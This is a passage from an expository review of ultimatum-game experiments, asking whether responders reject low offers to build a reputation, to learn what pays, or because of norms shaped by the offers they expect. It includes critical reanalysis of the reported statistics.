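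If responders reject offers to influence later ones, they should reject less as the end approaches. When proposers could see responders' decisions, the rejection rate fell from 40% in the first four rounds to 29% in the last four. When the decisions were hidden, it barely changed. Abbink and colleagues conclude that responders were building a reputation for their group. They also considered whether responders enjoy letting a proposer know he has lost money, but that pleasure should not fade towards the end.

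About half of this fall occurred because a larger share of the later 8–2 offers came from lenient sessions. In the strictest session, where responders at first rejected 82% of 8–2 offers, proposers made 11 such offers in the first half and only 4 in the second. In one of the most lenient, they made 22 and then 28. With every session weighted equally, the rejection rate fell only from 43% to 38%. Abbink and colleagues report p = 0.015 for the fall, but with six sessions their test gives a value that low only if the rate falls in all six. In one session it rose from 18% to 21%, so the p-value should be about 0.05.

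The rejections did affect proposers. After a rejected 8–2 offer, proposers switched to the equal split 44% of the time, compared with 11% after an accepted one. But the effect wore off quickly, since proposers went back to 8–2 after 46% of equal splits. If we chain these frequencies together, one rejection leads to roughly 0.6 extra equal splits in later rounds. Each gives the responder who receives it 3 units more than an 8–2 offer would, so a rejection that costs one responder 2 units brings the others about 1.7 in total.

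Occasional rejection was therefore a poor investment even for responders as a group. They earned the most in sessions where they rejected either very few or very many 8–2 offers, though twelve sessions are too few to establish this firmly. If responders reject 8–2 offers 37.5% of the time, a proposer earns 5 on average whichever split he chooses, so responders who reject at about that rate lose money without giving him a clear reason to change.

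Fehr and Fischbacher report a similar effect in *The nature of human altruism*, from an ordinary ultimatum game with ten rounds and a new partner each time. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the pie. With a pie of 10, that is 0.7 per round, so the increase would have to last three rounds for responders as a group to recover the loss from rejecting one offer of 2. Some of the increase may have happened without the rejection, because responders reject low offers, and a proposer whose offers vary will usually follow an unusually low one with a higher one.

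### A hundred rounds in groups of eight

Rejecting low offers to get better ones later makes more sense in a small group that plays for many rounds. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) divided 128 students in Jena into groups of four proposers and four responders. The students played 100 rounds in fixed roles and were randomly re-paired within their group, so each responder met each proposer about 25 times. All had taken part in at least one earlier ultimatum experiment, because Avrahami and colleagues couldn't find enough newcomers. Every round counted towards their earnings, at 4 cents a point.

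In each round, the proposer offered between 0 and 10 points. Before seeing the offer, the responder stated the smallest amount she would accept. Both then saw the offer, her threshold and the result. In half the groups, players also saw the median offer and median threshold in the other three pairs, and how many of those pairs had reached agreement.

Because the proposer sees her threshold, a responder can show that she is tough without giving up any money. If her threshold is 5 and he offers 5, he learns that she would have rejected 4. With direct response, where she only accepts or rejects the offer he makes, he would learn only that she accepts 5.

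Over the whole experiment, proposers offered 4.97 points on average and responders demanded 4.79. At the start, about 60% of players chose the equal split, offering 5 or demanding at least 5, and this share rose over the first 50 rounds. Of the 64 players in each role, 27 proposers and 21 responders insisted on an equal split throughout. The extra information about other pairs made little difference. On average, responders demanded 4.87 with it and 4.72 without it, and proposers offered 4.99 with it and 4.94 without it.

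The share of equal splits then dropped sharply in the last few rounds, mainly because responders lowered their demands. Few proposers took advantage of this. The late drop in demands is the best evidence that some responders had been protecting a reputation. If they had demanded 5 only because they disliked unequal splits or had come to regard 5 as normal, they would have had no reason to demand less just before the end, when offers were still close to 5.

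It's harder to tell whether responders were protecting their own future earnings or those of all responders. Suppose that by rejecting a 4, a responder permanently raises one proposer's offer to 5. She loses 4 points now and gains 1 each time she meets him again, which happens every fourth round on average. She needs more than 16 remaining rounds to come out ahead, while the four responders together need more than 4. A selfish responder should therefore stop rejecting offers of 4 at around round 84. Avrahami and colleagues describe the final phase as "very short", but this is only weak evidence that responders were protecting one another. A responder loses nothing by demanding 5 while proposers keep offering 5, so even a selfish one had little reason to lower her demand early.

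### Learning from regret

Avrahami and colleagues also tried to explain how players changed their choices between rounds. They assumed that players compare what they earned with what they could have earned, then shift their next choice in the direction that would have paid more.

If the offer is below the threshold, the proposer regrets losing 10 minus the threshold and should offer more, while the responder regrets losing the offer and should demand less. With an offer of 4 and a threshold of 5, the proposer's regret is 5 and the responder's is 4.

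If the offer is above the threshold, the proposer regrets paying more than he had to and should offer less. The responder loses no money, but she regrets revealing that she would settle for less. Avrahami and colleagues call this reputational regret, and it should lead her to demand more. If the offer equals the threshold, neither player has anything to regret.

They correlated each player's regret in one round with the change in their choice in the next, using the 80 players whose choices varied. The average correlation was 0.52 for proposers and 0.28 for responders in groups without the extra information, and 0.53 and 0.27 in groups with it. (The article swaps the headings for these correlations and for the average offers and demands.) In the groups with extra information, regret calculated from the median choices of the other pairs predicted these changes about as well, with correlations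 of 0.51 and 0.41. *Learning (Not) To Yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2010), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that regret accounted for about a third of the variation in proposers' changes and 15% of the variation in responders'.

Avrahami and colleagues had expected the difference between the roles, because proposers' regret varies more. When an offer fails, the proposer almost always loses at least 5 points, while the responder nearly always loses less than 5.

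However, a player who ignores the past can produce correlations like these. Suppose every responder demands 5, and a proposer tosses a coin each round to choose between offering 4 and 5. After offering 4, he has something to regret, and his next offer can only rise or stay the same. After offering 5, he has no regret, and his next offer can only fall or stay the same. The correlation between his regret and his next change is about 0.7. The same happens with a responder who tosses a coin to choose between demanding 4 and 5 when every offer is 5. Avrahami and colleagues don't compare their correlations with a benchmark of this kind, so the correlations are weak evidence that regret drives the changes.

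Regret can also lead responders to accept lower offers instead of holding out for better ones. A responder who has just rejected a 2 regrets the lost money and lowers her threshold. Both regret and learning what offer is normal fit the finding that responders accept more readily after a lower preceding offer. But a responder regrets lost money only if she rejected the preceding offer, while she can learn what is normal even from an offer she accepted.

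### Fixed partners and visible records

When a responder keeps the same partner, she gets all the benefit of any better offers her rejections bring. In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) had people play repeatedly against the same opponent and found more competitive behavior and more frequent conflict than in the usual design with changing partners. He also found a significant number of "tough" players, along with the "fair" ones familiar from earlier experiments. The more frequent conflict makes sense if both sides hold out, since a proposer can also keep making low offers to teach the responder to accept them.

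A responder can gain a personal reputation even when her partners change, if proposers can see her record. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, responders met a new proposer in each of ten rounds, and their records were either visible to proposers or hidden. When responders moved from hidden to visible records, their average threshold immediately rose from about 3 to more than 4 out of 10. When they moved the other way, it fell. Of 94 responders, 82% set higher thresholds when proposers could see their past rejections, and the rest hardly changed theirs. This fits the evolutionary model in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), in which fairness evolves if proposers can find out what a responder has accepted in the past.

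So responders understand when toughness can bring them better offers later, but they still demand about 3 when it can't earn them a personal reputation. This may be a habit from everyday life, where they usually meet people again. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, argue against this explanation because people in experiments clearly distinguish between partners and strangers. In one experiment where people could punish those who contributed too little to a shared good, they contributed 95% of their money in lasting groups and between 60% and 70% in one-time encounters. People therefore adjust to the situation, but perhaps not completely, so some of the demand for 3 could still be habit.

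Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, work out when refusing low offers can survive between fixed partners. In each round of their model, the proposer offers either half the pie or a small share *l*, and the responder simultaneously demands either half or *l*. Another round follows with probability *δ*.

Suppose proposers copy the responder's last demand and responders always demand half, so that they split the pie equally in every round. If a few proposers who always offer *l* and a few responders who always accept it enter the population, neither type spreads, however long the game lasts. The new proposers earn nothing from responders who demand half, and the new responders get half only in the first round, before proposers copy their low demands.

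If responders instead start by demanding half and then copy the proposer's last offer, stingy proposers can do well in long games. They earn nothing in the first round and keep 1 − *l* in every later one. Fair play resists these invaders only if

*δ* < 0.5 / (1 − *l*)

With *l* at 5% of the pie, *δ* has to be below about 0.53, which means an expected length of at most 2.1 rounds.

Tough responders can also disappear from the population while offers are good. Flexible responders earn as much as tough ones against a proposer who copies demands, because both get half in every round, and they earn more against a stingy proposer. The flexible responders who remain then give way when stingy proposers return. In Mandal and colleagues' long-run calculations, equal splits were more common when *δ* was 0.3 than when it was 0.9.

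### Why the pooled result is hard to explain this way

If a responder rejects low offers to get better ones later, she gains the most from doing so in round 1 of a ten-round session and nothing in round 10, so she should accept low offers more often as the session goes on. Cooper and Dutcher found that responders accepted them less often. Abbink and colleagues' experiment is a fairly close comparison because it used direct response and offers of exactly 20% of the pie, and its responders became somewhat more lenient. List and Cherry's responders also became more lenient in late rounds.

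The account also fits poorly with how responders treat larger offers. A responder who holds out for half has to reject an offer of 4 out of 10. In Avrahami and colleagues' experiment, to the extent that responders' demands rose, their acceptance of a 4 fell. In the pooled data, however, responders became more willing to accept relatively large offers.

A defender of this view could reply that responders need several rounds to learn that rejecting low offers raises later ones. This is plausible when they play 100 rounds in a group of eight and proposers see the responders' thresholds. But in a ten-round session with direct response, a responder sees only the offers she receives and usually can't tell whether she has met a proposer before. The average offer in the pooled data also stayed at about 42% of the pie, so she would have seen little sign that rejections were raising offers.

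Comparing the pooled sessions by type of matching would be a useful test. If responders reject to raise their own later offers, the fall in acceptance of low offers should be weaker or absent in sessions where no pair met twice. If they reject out of loyalty to other responders, the fall could be just as large in those sessions, but responders would still have less reason to reject as the session nears its end.

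The effect of the preceding offer is also evidence against deliberate teaching. In the pooled data, responders became more willing to accept after a low offer in the previous round. A low offer suggests that proposers still have something to learn, so a responder who wanted to teach them should, if anything, become stricter.

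## Do responders learn to accept low offers?

If responders learn which choices earn them more money, they should accept low offers more often as they gain experience, provided they get enough low offers and the stakes are high enough. Ordinary sessions have small pies and hardly any low offers, so they test this poorly. Experimenters have therefore tried raising the stakes, getting proposers to make more low offers, giving responders extra practice, and changing the payoffs so that fairness matters less.

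### Larger pies

Under the Roth–Erev rule, a responder learns faster when her payoffs are large compared with her starting propensities. In the earlier example, with propensities of 5 each for accepting and rejecting, accepting 1 out of 10 raised her chance of accepting the next such offer from 50% to 55%. If the pie is 25 times larger and her starting propensities are the same, accepting the same share once raises that chance to 30/35, or 86%.

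In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) ran games in the Slovak Republic with pies of 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of work at the average wage. Each of the 82 responders received ten offers, all from different anonymous proposers.

Responders rejected 26% of offers below half the pie at the lowest stakes, 16% at the middle stakes and 14% at the highest. The fall was clearest for offers just under 40%, where they rejected 11 of 27 at the lowest stakes, 3 of 31 at the middle stakes and none of 13 at the highest. But even at the highest stakes, they rejected 9 of the 16 offers between 20% and 25%, and each of those rejections cost the responder more than 12 hours' wages.

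If responders rejected less at high stakes because they learned faster, the gap in rejection rates between stake levels should have grown from round to round. Slonim and Roth found no sign of this (p > 0.90). They couldn't detect a gap in the first round either, but that round had only 49 offers below half the pie. In 500 simulated data sets with a true gap as large as their estimate, a test on the first round alone detected it at the 5% level less than one time in twenty. So the gap may well have been there from the start, because rejecting costs more when the pie is larger.

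Across all stake levels, responders rejected offers of a given size less often as the ten rounds went on, but the decline wasn't significant (p = 0.16). On the estimated trend, a responder who rejected some offer half the time in round 1 would reject it about 35% of the time in round 10. The true figure for round 10 could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 55%, so the data are compatible with a lot of learning or none. Like Fischbacher and colleagues' equation, this one assumed the same trend for offers of every size.

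Rejections were significantly lower in round 10 than in the other rounds (p = 0.019). Slonim and Roth say this may be an end effect or noise. They tested each of the ten rounds separately, and ten such tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in six.

The learning account explained the proposers' behavior better. Their offers fell more over time at the higher stakes. When Slonim and Roth simulated the experiment with the Roth–Erev rule, the simulated offers moved in the same direction as the real ones, though more slowly. Whatever propensities they started with, the simulated proposers learned to offer less to responders from the middle and high stakes and more to responders from the low stakes.

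One proposer offered 5 points out of 1,000 in every round, even though nine of his ten responders refused. If Cooper and Dutcher kept him in their pooled data, he made 5 of the 26 early offers below 10% of the pie and 5 of the 14 late ones, so more than a third of the late evidence on offers this small would come from responses to him.

### More low offers

List and Cherry varied the high-stakes design by having proposers earn their role. In their experiment, 28% of offers were below a quarter of the pie, so the average responder would have received nearly three such offers in ten rounds. Responders in the pooled sessions received an average of 0.4 offers below a fifth of the pie.

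With this larger sample, List and Cherry found that responders became less likely to reject an offer of a given size as they gained experience, but only when the stakes were high. This is the best evidence that responders learn to accept low offers in a game close to the ordinary ultimatum game.

The timing fits the learning account poorly, though. People who learn by trial and error change fastest at the beginning, but most of the fall in rejections came in the last few rounds. Cooper and Kagel think reputation explains this better, since responders have less to gain from holding out as the end approaches.

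But reputation doesn't obviously explain why the fall appeared only at high stakes. If the pie is ten times larger, rejecting a low offer costs a responder ten times as much, but any better offers she gets later are also worth ten times as much. A selfish responder would therefore make the same choice at both stake levels. So the effect of stakes fits learning what pays, while the timing fits reputation, and neither account explains both without further assumptions.

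Earned roles cause a further problem because they may change what a responder considers fair. Suppose she gains one unit of utility for each unit of money she receives and loses two for each unit by which the offer falls below what she considers fair. If she considers 5 out of 10 fair, accepting an offer of 2.5 is worth 2.5 − 2 × 2.5 = −2.5, so she rejects it. If she thinks a proposer who earned his role may fairly keep 7, she considers 3 fair, and accepting the same offer is worth 2.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, so she accepts it.

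The responder may not apply the lower standard from the start. She might begin with the usual belief that people should split evenly, meet several proposers who all keep 7 or more, and conclude that this is how people treat earned roles. She would then accept more low offers because her view of a fair offer had changed, even if she had learned nothing new about which choice earns her more.

A responder would have some reason to change her view even if the proposers had earned nothing, because frequent low offers lower the offer she expects. Norm learning therefore also predicts that responders will become more lenient in List and Cherry's experiment, but it has the same problem with timing. If a responder's expectation moves three tenths of the way towards each new offer, about two thirds of the adjustment is complete after three rounds.

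### Twice as much practice

The learning account depends on proposers learning faster than responders. Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, tested this by running some sessions with twice as many proposers as responders, so each responder played two games for every one a proposer played. According to Cooper and Kagel, the design kept players from knowing which kind of session they were in.

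The Roth–Erev rule predicts only a small difference. In the earlier example with equal numbers on both sides, average acceptance of an offer of 1 out of 10 rose from 20% to about 26% in ten rounds. If responders play twice as often, it rises to about 32% instead.

Cooper and colleagues did find lower rejection rates in the sessions with extra proposers. They also found that responders who had received low offers in the past were more likely to accept low offers. They write that the experiment made the predicted learning by responders visible for the first time, but "visible" is a little generous, since the difference doesn't show in the raw data and Cooper and Kagel describe the estimated effects as moderate. (They also mention a study by Armantier, mainly about unequal starting wealth, in which a fitted learning model gave some evidence that responders learn.)

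A responder who learns what offer is normal could behave the same way. Suppose she starts by expecting 5 out of 10, every proposer offers 4.2, and each offer moves her expectation three tenths of the way towards it. After two games she expects about 4.6. If she minds disappointment as much as the responder in the earlier example, an offer of 3 is worth about −0.2 to her, so she rejects it. A responder with twice as much practice has played four games by then and expects about 4.4. The same offer is worth about 0.2 to her, so she accepts it.

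This works only if responders start by expecting too much. If their initial expectations are right on average, the overall rejection rate might still fall a little, because proposers make far more middling offers than very low ones, and responders become more lenient about the middling ones.

Norm learning also explains why responders become more likely to accept after a history of low offers, even if they rejected them all. Under the basic Roth–Erev rule, this happens only if they accepted some of those offers.

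How the gap between the two kinds of session changes over time might help to separate the two accounts. Cooper and colleagues found that it didn't widen, which Cooper and Kagel say is what we'd expect if learning slows down. In the Roth–Erev example above, however, the gap does widen, from about 1 percentage point after the first round to 3 after the fifth and 6 after the tenth. In the example with expectations, it is largest after two rounds and then shrinks, because both kinds of responder end up expecting 4.2. The finding therefore favours norm learning, but only weakly, since other starting propensities could make the gap in the Roth–Erev example level off sooner.

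### Payment by rank

Andreoni and Blanchard (2002), in *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, tried to remove fairness altogether. They recruited 120 people in Milwaukee, who made one decision a day on a website for ten days. Proposers offered a share of 100 tokens, and responders stated the smallest offer they would take. Each person played one of three games:

- In the standard game, each player met one new partner a day, and a token was worth 5 cents.
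- In the round-robin game, each player's choice applied against all ten players on the other side, and the player earned the average result.
- In the tournament, the scores were the same as in the round-robin game, but responders competed with other responders for prizes, and proposers with other proposers. The best score of the day earned $5 and the worst earned nothing.

In the tournament, a responder has little reason to resent a low offer. If she accepts every offer, a stingy proposer can't make her poorer than the other responders, because they all face the same ten proposers. Rejecting his offer can only lower her rank, and it doesn't reduce the total prize money the proposers share.

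The average demand in the standard and round-robin games stayed at about 20% of the pie, with no trend over the ten days. In the tournament it started at about the same level but fell to about 10% by the last round. The averages diverged mostly in the second half. Even then, no more than 40% of tournament responders in either session demanded only 0 or 1 token.

Andreoni and Blanchard conclude that, by the last round, fairness accounted for about half of what responders demanded in the round-robin game and incomplete learning for the rest. They get this split by attributing the whole gap between the round-robin game and the tournament to fairness.

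But the tournament also changes how much money a responder loses by rejecting. Suppose nine proposers offer 40 tokens and one offers 10, and all the other responders accept everything. In the round-robin game, a responder who rejects the 10 lowers her average from 37 tokens to 36, which costs her 5 cents. In the tournament, the same rejection drops her from a tie with everyone else to last place. Tied players each earn the average prize, about $2.33, and the last player gets nothing, so the rejection costs her more than forty times as much. So a player who cared only about money would probably also learn faster in the tournament, and some of the gap that Andreoni and Blanchard attribute to fairness may be due to the stronger incentive.

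The samples were also small, with ten responders per game in each of the two sessions. The difference in demands between the tournament and the round-robin game was barely significant at the 5% level in one session (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.092). Players forgot to log on for about a tenth of the decisions, and the website then repeated their previous choice.

Still, the tournament gives fairly good evidence that responders can learn what earns them more, because changes in expected offers don't explain how their demands changed. In one session, the average offer in the tournament fell to 20% of the pie by the last round. In the other it ended at 50%, higher than in either of the other games. If responders had based their demands on the offers they were used to, their demands in these two sessions should have ended far apart, but they ended at about 10% in both.

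The standard game is closer to the experiments in the pooled data, and in it the average demand didn't fall, even though people had a whole day to think about each decision. A flat average fits fixed tastes, and it also fits norm learning if some responders raised their demands while others lowered theirs. It fits less well with learning what pays, though a responder who cared only about money would learn little from ten rounds with few low offers.

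### A rejection that rewards the proposer

None of the experiments so far shows whether responders care about anything besides their own money. Abbink, Bolton and Sadrieh (2001), in *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested this with two versions of the simplified game described earlier, in which the proposer chooses between a 5–5 and an 8–2 split. A responder who rejects the 8–2 split gets nothing in either version. The proposer also gets nothing in the punishment version, but gets 10 in the reward version.

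The computer picked one version at random for each session. Only the responders knew which one. If responders learn only from their own earnings, the two versions should produce the same behavior, because in both, accepting earns a responder 2 and rejecting earns her 0. The proposers can't cause a difference either, since both versions look the same to them.

Responders rejected 19.6% of 8–2 offers in the punishment version and 5.9% in the reward version. These averages come from ten sessions with 160 people in Germany, who played eight rounds and never had the same partner twice. Randomly reshuffling the ten session averages gives a difference at least this large in the same direction 2% of the time. Sixteen of the 40 responders in the punishment version rejected at least once, nine of them more than once. In the reward version nine rejected, but only two more than once, so many of those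 rejections may have been mistakes.

Ishihara (石原), in *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰* ("Adaptive learning and punishment in the ultimatum game"), repeated the experiment with students in Japan in 2002 and found a much larger difference. Responders rejected 54.6% of 8–2 offers in the punishment version and 5.3% in the reward version. Only seven sessions were usable, but every punishment session had a higher rejection rate than every reward session, which would happen by chance one time in 35. The players used their own mobile phones and received a different basic payment, so the high Japanese figure doesn't necessarily reflect a cultural difference.

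Roth and Erev gave responders in different countries different starting propensities. Doing the same for the two versions would assume that responders already care about the proposer's payoff, because the versions differ only in what the proposer gets after a rejection. The learning account was meant to avoid that assumption. Cooper and Kagel add that the learning models don't fit the data especially well even with separate starting values.

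*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) reports that simulated learners who responded only to their monetary payoffs matched real responders well in the punishment version, but rejected offers more often than real responders did in the reward version. A good fit to the ordinary ultimatum game is therefore weak evidence that responders learn only from money, because slow learners and people who want to punish the proposer can behave alike in that game.

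The experiment is also an unusually good test of whether responders learn. In the punishment version, 81% of offers were 8–2, so the 40 responders faced an offer of exactly 20% of the pie about 260 times. The seven pooled experiments have 153 offers below 20%. Ishihara reports that the rejection rate in the punishment version did not trend up or down over the eight rounds. In the reward version it seemed to fall, but not significantly. The Japanese results were similar.

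Proposers, by contrast, did learn from their own experience. They made fewer 8–2 offers after rejections and more after acceptances, and a rejection had about twice the effect of an acceptance.

The lack of a trend among responders is a problem for the simple version of norm learning too. If a responder starts by expecting 5, receives only offers of 2, and moves her expectation three tenths of the way toward each offer, her expectation falls to 4.1, 3.5, 3.0 and then 2.7. With the same sensitivity to disappointment as before, she rejects the first four offers and accepts the fifth. If many responders were like her, rejections should have dropped sharply about halfway through the session.

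The responders may have kept the equal split as their standard because it was always one of the proposer's two options. A responder who got 2 knew that the proposer could have given her 5. In an ordinary game, where he can offer any amount, her idea of what he should have offered may depend more on the offers she has seen before.

### Whether these results contradict the pooled data

The finding of no significant trend in the Slovak Republic conflicts less than it seems to with the fall in acceptance of the lowest offers. Cooper and Dutcher included Slonim and Roth's data, so the Slovak finding isn't independent evidence against that fall.

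Lower rejection rates in the sessions with extra proposers are also consistent with the fall in acceptance of low offers in the pooled data. Most offers that responders might reject are between 20% and 40% of the pie, and acceptance of those rises in the pooled data too. These sessions would contradict that fall only if extra practice made responders more willing to accept offers of 20% or less.

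List and Cherry's result is harder to reconcile. More than a quarter of their offers were below 25% of the pie, so the fall in rejections probably didn't come only from middling offers. But their responders often saw low offers, from proposers who had earned their position, so they had more reason than usual to come to see such offers as normal. Norm learning can therefore raise acceptance there and lower it in the pooled sessions, where low offers were rare. If responders were instead learning what pays, acceptance should rise in both.

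The tournament shows that responders can learn to accept when accepting clearly pays and no one is treating them unfairly. This is consistent with acceptance falling in a game where a low offer leaves the responder with less than the proposer.

The frequency of low offers can't be the whole explanation, though. Low offers were far more common in the punishment version of Abbink and colleagues' game than in List and Cherry's experiment, yet responders in the punishment version didn't become significantly more lenient. The two experiments also differ in stakes, how proposers got their role and what they could offer, so comparing them can't show how much frequency matters. A cleaner test would keep the rules and payoffs the same for everyone and vary only the offers that responders see.

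## Does changing what responders expect change what they accept?

If responders learn norms from experience, those used to generous offers should reject low offers more often than those used to stingy ones. If their tastes are fixed, what they are used to shouldn't matter. Some experimenters have asked responders what they expect. Others have tried to change those expectations, either with real offers or by telling responders, sometimes untruthfully, how proposers usually behave.

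### Responders who state their expectations

*Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game* (Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky, 2015) used a design close to a standard ultimatum game. In Israel, 68 students played five rounds in fixed roles, with random re-pairing and a pie of 50 shekels (about $14). All offers came from real proposers. Before seeing each offer, the responder wrote down the offer she expected and the smallest offer she thought other responders would accept.

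For an offer of a given size, responders were about 0.7 percentage points more likely to reject for each extra percentage point of the pie they had expected. Lowering the offer by one percentage point of the pie raised the chance of rejection by about 1.7 points. Responders who thought that others would demand more also rejected more often.

But nobody manipulated these expectations. A responder who thinks half is the only fair offer may both predict half and reject anything less, so her prediction could reflect her standard of fairness without influencing it.

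It's also unclear how much the responders learned from the offers. When an offer differed from what a responder had expected, her next prediction moved toward it by about a sixth of the difference (p = 0.018). Some of this movement could be a statistical artefact. Suppose each responder has a fixed belief, and her stated predictions fluctuate randomly around it. After an unusually high prediction, the offer will probably fall short and her next prediction will probably be lower, even though her belief hasn't changed. If such fluctuations made up half the variance in the predictions, the regression would show movement of about 13% of the difference even if nobody learned anything.

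The averages don't show much learning either. Offers fell from 46% of the pie in round 1 to 37% in round 5, while the average prediction rose from 43% to 45%. If responders had closed a sixth of the gap between their prediction and the offer after each round, the average prediction would have dropped to about 42%.

The stated beliefs are more useful for checking where expectations start. Norm learning can lower acceptance of low offers only if some people begin by expecting too little. In the first round, Azar and colleagues' responders' predictions were nearly right on average, and few were very pessimistic. Over all five rounds, only 15 of the 170 predictions were at or below 30% of the pie, and only 2 at or below 20%.

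*Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* reports the beliefs of 62 people before they had played. On average they expected 42.5% of the pie, almost exactly the average offer in Cooper and Dutcher's pooled data. Their expectations had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If these followed a bell curve, about 13% of people would expect less than 30%, close to the earlier estimate of 12%. So responders don't all begin by expecting an equal split, and some are probably pessimists, though perhaps only a few.

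### Generous and stingy markets

Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018), changed what responders were accustomed to by exposing them to real offers. They randomly assigned people in Zurich to one of two markets for 15 rounds. In the generous market, two proposers competed for one responder, who could accept either offer or neither. In the stingy market, two responders faced one proposer, and if both accepted, the computer randomly chose which of them got the deal. Everyone then played 15 rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game, with one proposer and one responder. Players knew that there would be a second part but not what it would be.

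The pie was 100 chips, each worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required an offer of 75 chips. Offers averaged 78 chips in the generous market and 31 in the stingy one.

In the ultimatum game, responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. In the first round, before they had seen any offers in the new game, those from the generous market demanded 49 chips on average (about 24% of the total money) and those from the stingy market 36 (about 16%). A responder with the stingy market's average threshold would therefore accept an offer of 20%, while one with the generous market's would reject it.

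Responders from the generous market were less willing to accept low offers. Fixed tastes can't explain this difference, because responders were assigned to markets at random. Rarer mistakes can't explain it either, since both groups had equal practice. Responders used to earning a lot might find a payoff of zero especially painful, but that would make them more willing to accept, not less.

Holding out for better offers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Herz and Taubinsky re-paired players at random to prevent it, but each responder had only five possible proposers. With 14 rounds left, a responder whose rejection permanently raised one proposer's offers by 5 chips would gain 14 chips on average. A responder used to generous proposers might expect proposers to give in more easily. Herz and Taubinsky reply that, in Cooper and Dutcher's pooled data, responders behaved no differently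 when they could meet a partner again than when they couldn't. This makes holding out a less likely explanation for both Herz and Taubinsky's result and the pooled result.

The gap between the two groups narrowed by about 0.44 chips per round, which implies a fall from roughly 13 chips to 7 over the 15 rounds, though the article elsewhere gives the final gap as about 10. If a responder's expectation moved 30% of the way towards each new offer, the market would have almost no effect on it after ten rounds. If she gave equal weight to every offer she had seen, the market would still account for about half of her expectation at the end. The slow decline therefore fits the Bayesian version of norm learning better.

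However, proposers also helped maintain the gap. They didn't know which market their responders had come from, but they soon learned to offer more to the groups that demanded more, so responders from the generous market kept getting better offers.

### Offers that responders only observed

A responder in the generous market sees high offers and also earns a lot, so either could explain why she demands more. Herz and Taubinsky ran two more experiments to separate these influences, bringing the total to 444 people.

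In one experiment, players switched roles after the market phase, so that former proposers became responders. Those who had competed against another proposer had seen high offers but earned little, while those who had faced two competing responders had seen low offers and earned a lot. In the other experiment, players kept their roles, but everyone saw the average offer in both markets after each round. The responders then had the same information and differed only in what they had earned.

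| Responders in the ultimatum game | Average offer seen in the market phase | Own average share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Same role, generous market | 57% | 62% |
| Same role, stingy market | 14% | 7% |
| Switched role, generous market | 58% | 19% |
| Switched role, stingy market | 22% | 70% |
| Saw both markets, played in the generous one | 43% | 66% |
| Saw both markets, played in the stingy one | 43% | 7% |

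People demanded 2.6 chips more in the first round of the ultimatum game when the average offer they had seen was 10 percentage points higher, and 1.3 chips more when their own share of the money had been 10 points higher. Herz and Taubinsky attribute between 50% and 75% of the gap between the markets to the offers people had observed. The effect of observed offers faded as players saw new ones and was no longer significant after round 8, while the effect of past earnings stayed fairly stable.

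People who learn only from their own payoffs, as in the Roth–Erev rule, would not respond to offers they merely observe. In the experiment with switched roles, the new responders had never accepted or rejected an offer, so they had no earnings from either choice to learn from. A broader learning rule might also let them learn from what they would have earned by accepting the offers they saw. Under that rule, seeing high offers would make them more willing to accept, because accepting a positive offer always earns more than rejecting it.

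The effect of past earnings is easier to explain as responders learning what pays. A responder with two competing proposers always rejects at least one offer and still earns a lot, so she may learn that it pays to be choosy. A responder who competes with another responder earns nothing whenever she rejects.

Herz and Taubinsky also estimated what share of the money responders considered fair at the start of the ultimatum game. In their model, this is a weighted average, with 54% of the weight on an equal split, 33% on the offers responders had seen and 13% on responders' own past share. If so, responders never entirely give up the equal split as a standard, which would help to keep offers from falling towards zero.

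The data also fit a model in which responders always consider half fair, but the market changes how much they mind getting less. In terms of the earlier model, the market might have changed the expected offer *f* or the sensitivity *a*, and Herz and Taubinsky can't tell which. They also leave open how much of the effect of observation comes from what people expected proposers to offer. A fully rational player would realize that the new game had different rules and would not expect the market's offers to continue.

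### Telling responders what to expect

An experimenter can also describe the proposers to responders and then show everyone similar offers. This makes expectations easy to control, but the description is usually false.

In *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, 62 people each responded to 180 offers from a pie of €20. The offers supposedly came from four groups of people in an earlier experiment. Before every five offers, participants saw a chart of what one group had supposedly offered before. The experimenters had designed the charts to differ in the average offer and in how widely offers varied. They had also chosen the offers participants received, two thirds of which matched the charts.

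Participants demanded more from groups with a high average offer. Their estimated threshold rose by about €0.90, or 4% to 5% of the pie. When a group's past offers varied widely, participants applied their thresholds less strictly and accepted more of the lowest offers, although this was clear only for groups with a high average. Perhaps a low offer seems less insulting when people know such offers occur now and then.

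Half of the participants (31) clearly changed their decisions with the charts, 24 behaved much as they would if they simply disliked unequal splits, and 7 accepted every offer. The classification test was strict, so it may have missed some people who responded to the charts. But it also counted any change in behavior, including rejecting less when the chart showed higher offers.

A further problem is that every offer appeared next to the chart, with an arrow marking where it fell. Participants could easily have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to compare the two.

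In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, Giorgetta, Grecucci and colleagues (2021) told 38 students in Italy about two groups of proposers. One group supposedly tended to offer €4 or €5 out of €10, and the other €1 or €2. Each student then received 20 offers from each group, and both sets contained four offers each of €1, €2, €3, €4 and €5.

The students rejected more of the low offers when they came from the supposedly fair group. The difference was largest for offers of €2, which Giorgetta and colleagues think people find ambiguous. An offer of €1 is plainly low, so a description of the proposer changes little. This fits the pooled data fairly well, since acceptance in those data falls for offers of 20% or less. The students were told that their pay would depend on their choices, but they all got €10.

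Their expectations also moved towards the offers they received. They initially expected an average of €1.87 from the supposedly stingy group. After 20 offers averaging €3, they expected €2.66, closing about 70% of the gap. Under the updating rule with a fixed learning speed, they closed only about 6% of the remaining gap with each offer. They may have learned slowly because they still gave some weight to what the experimenter had told them.

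### Changing the offers partway through

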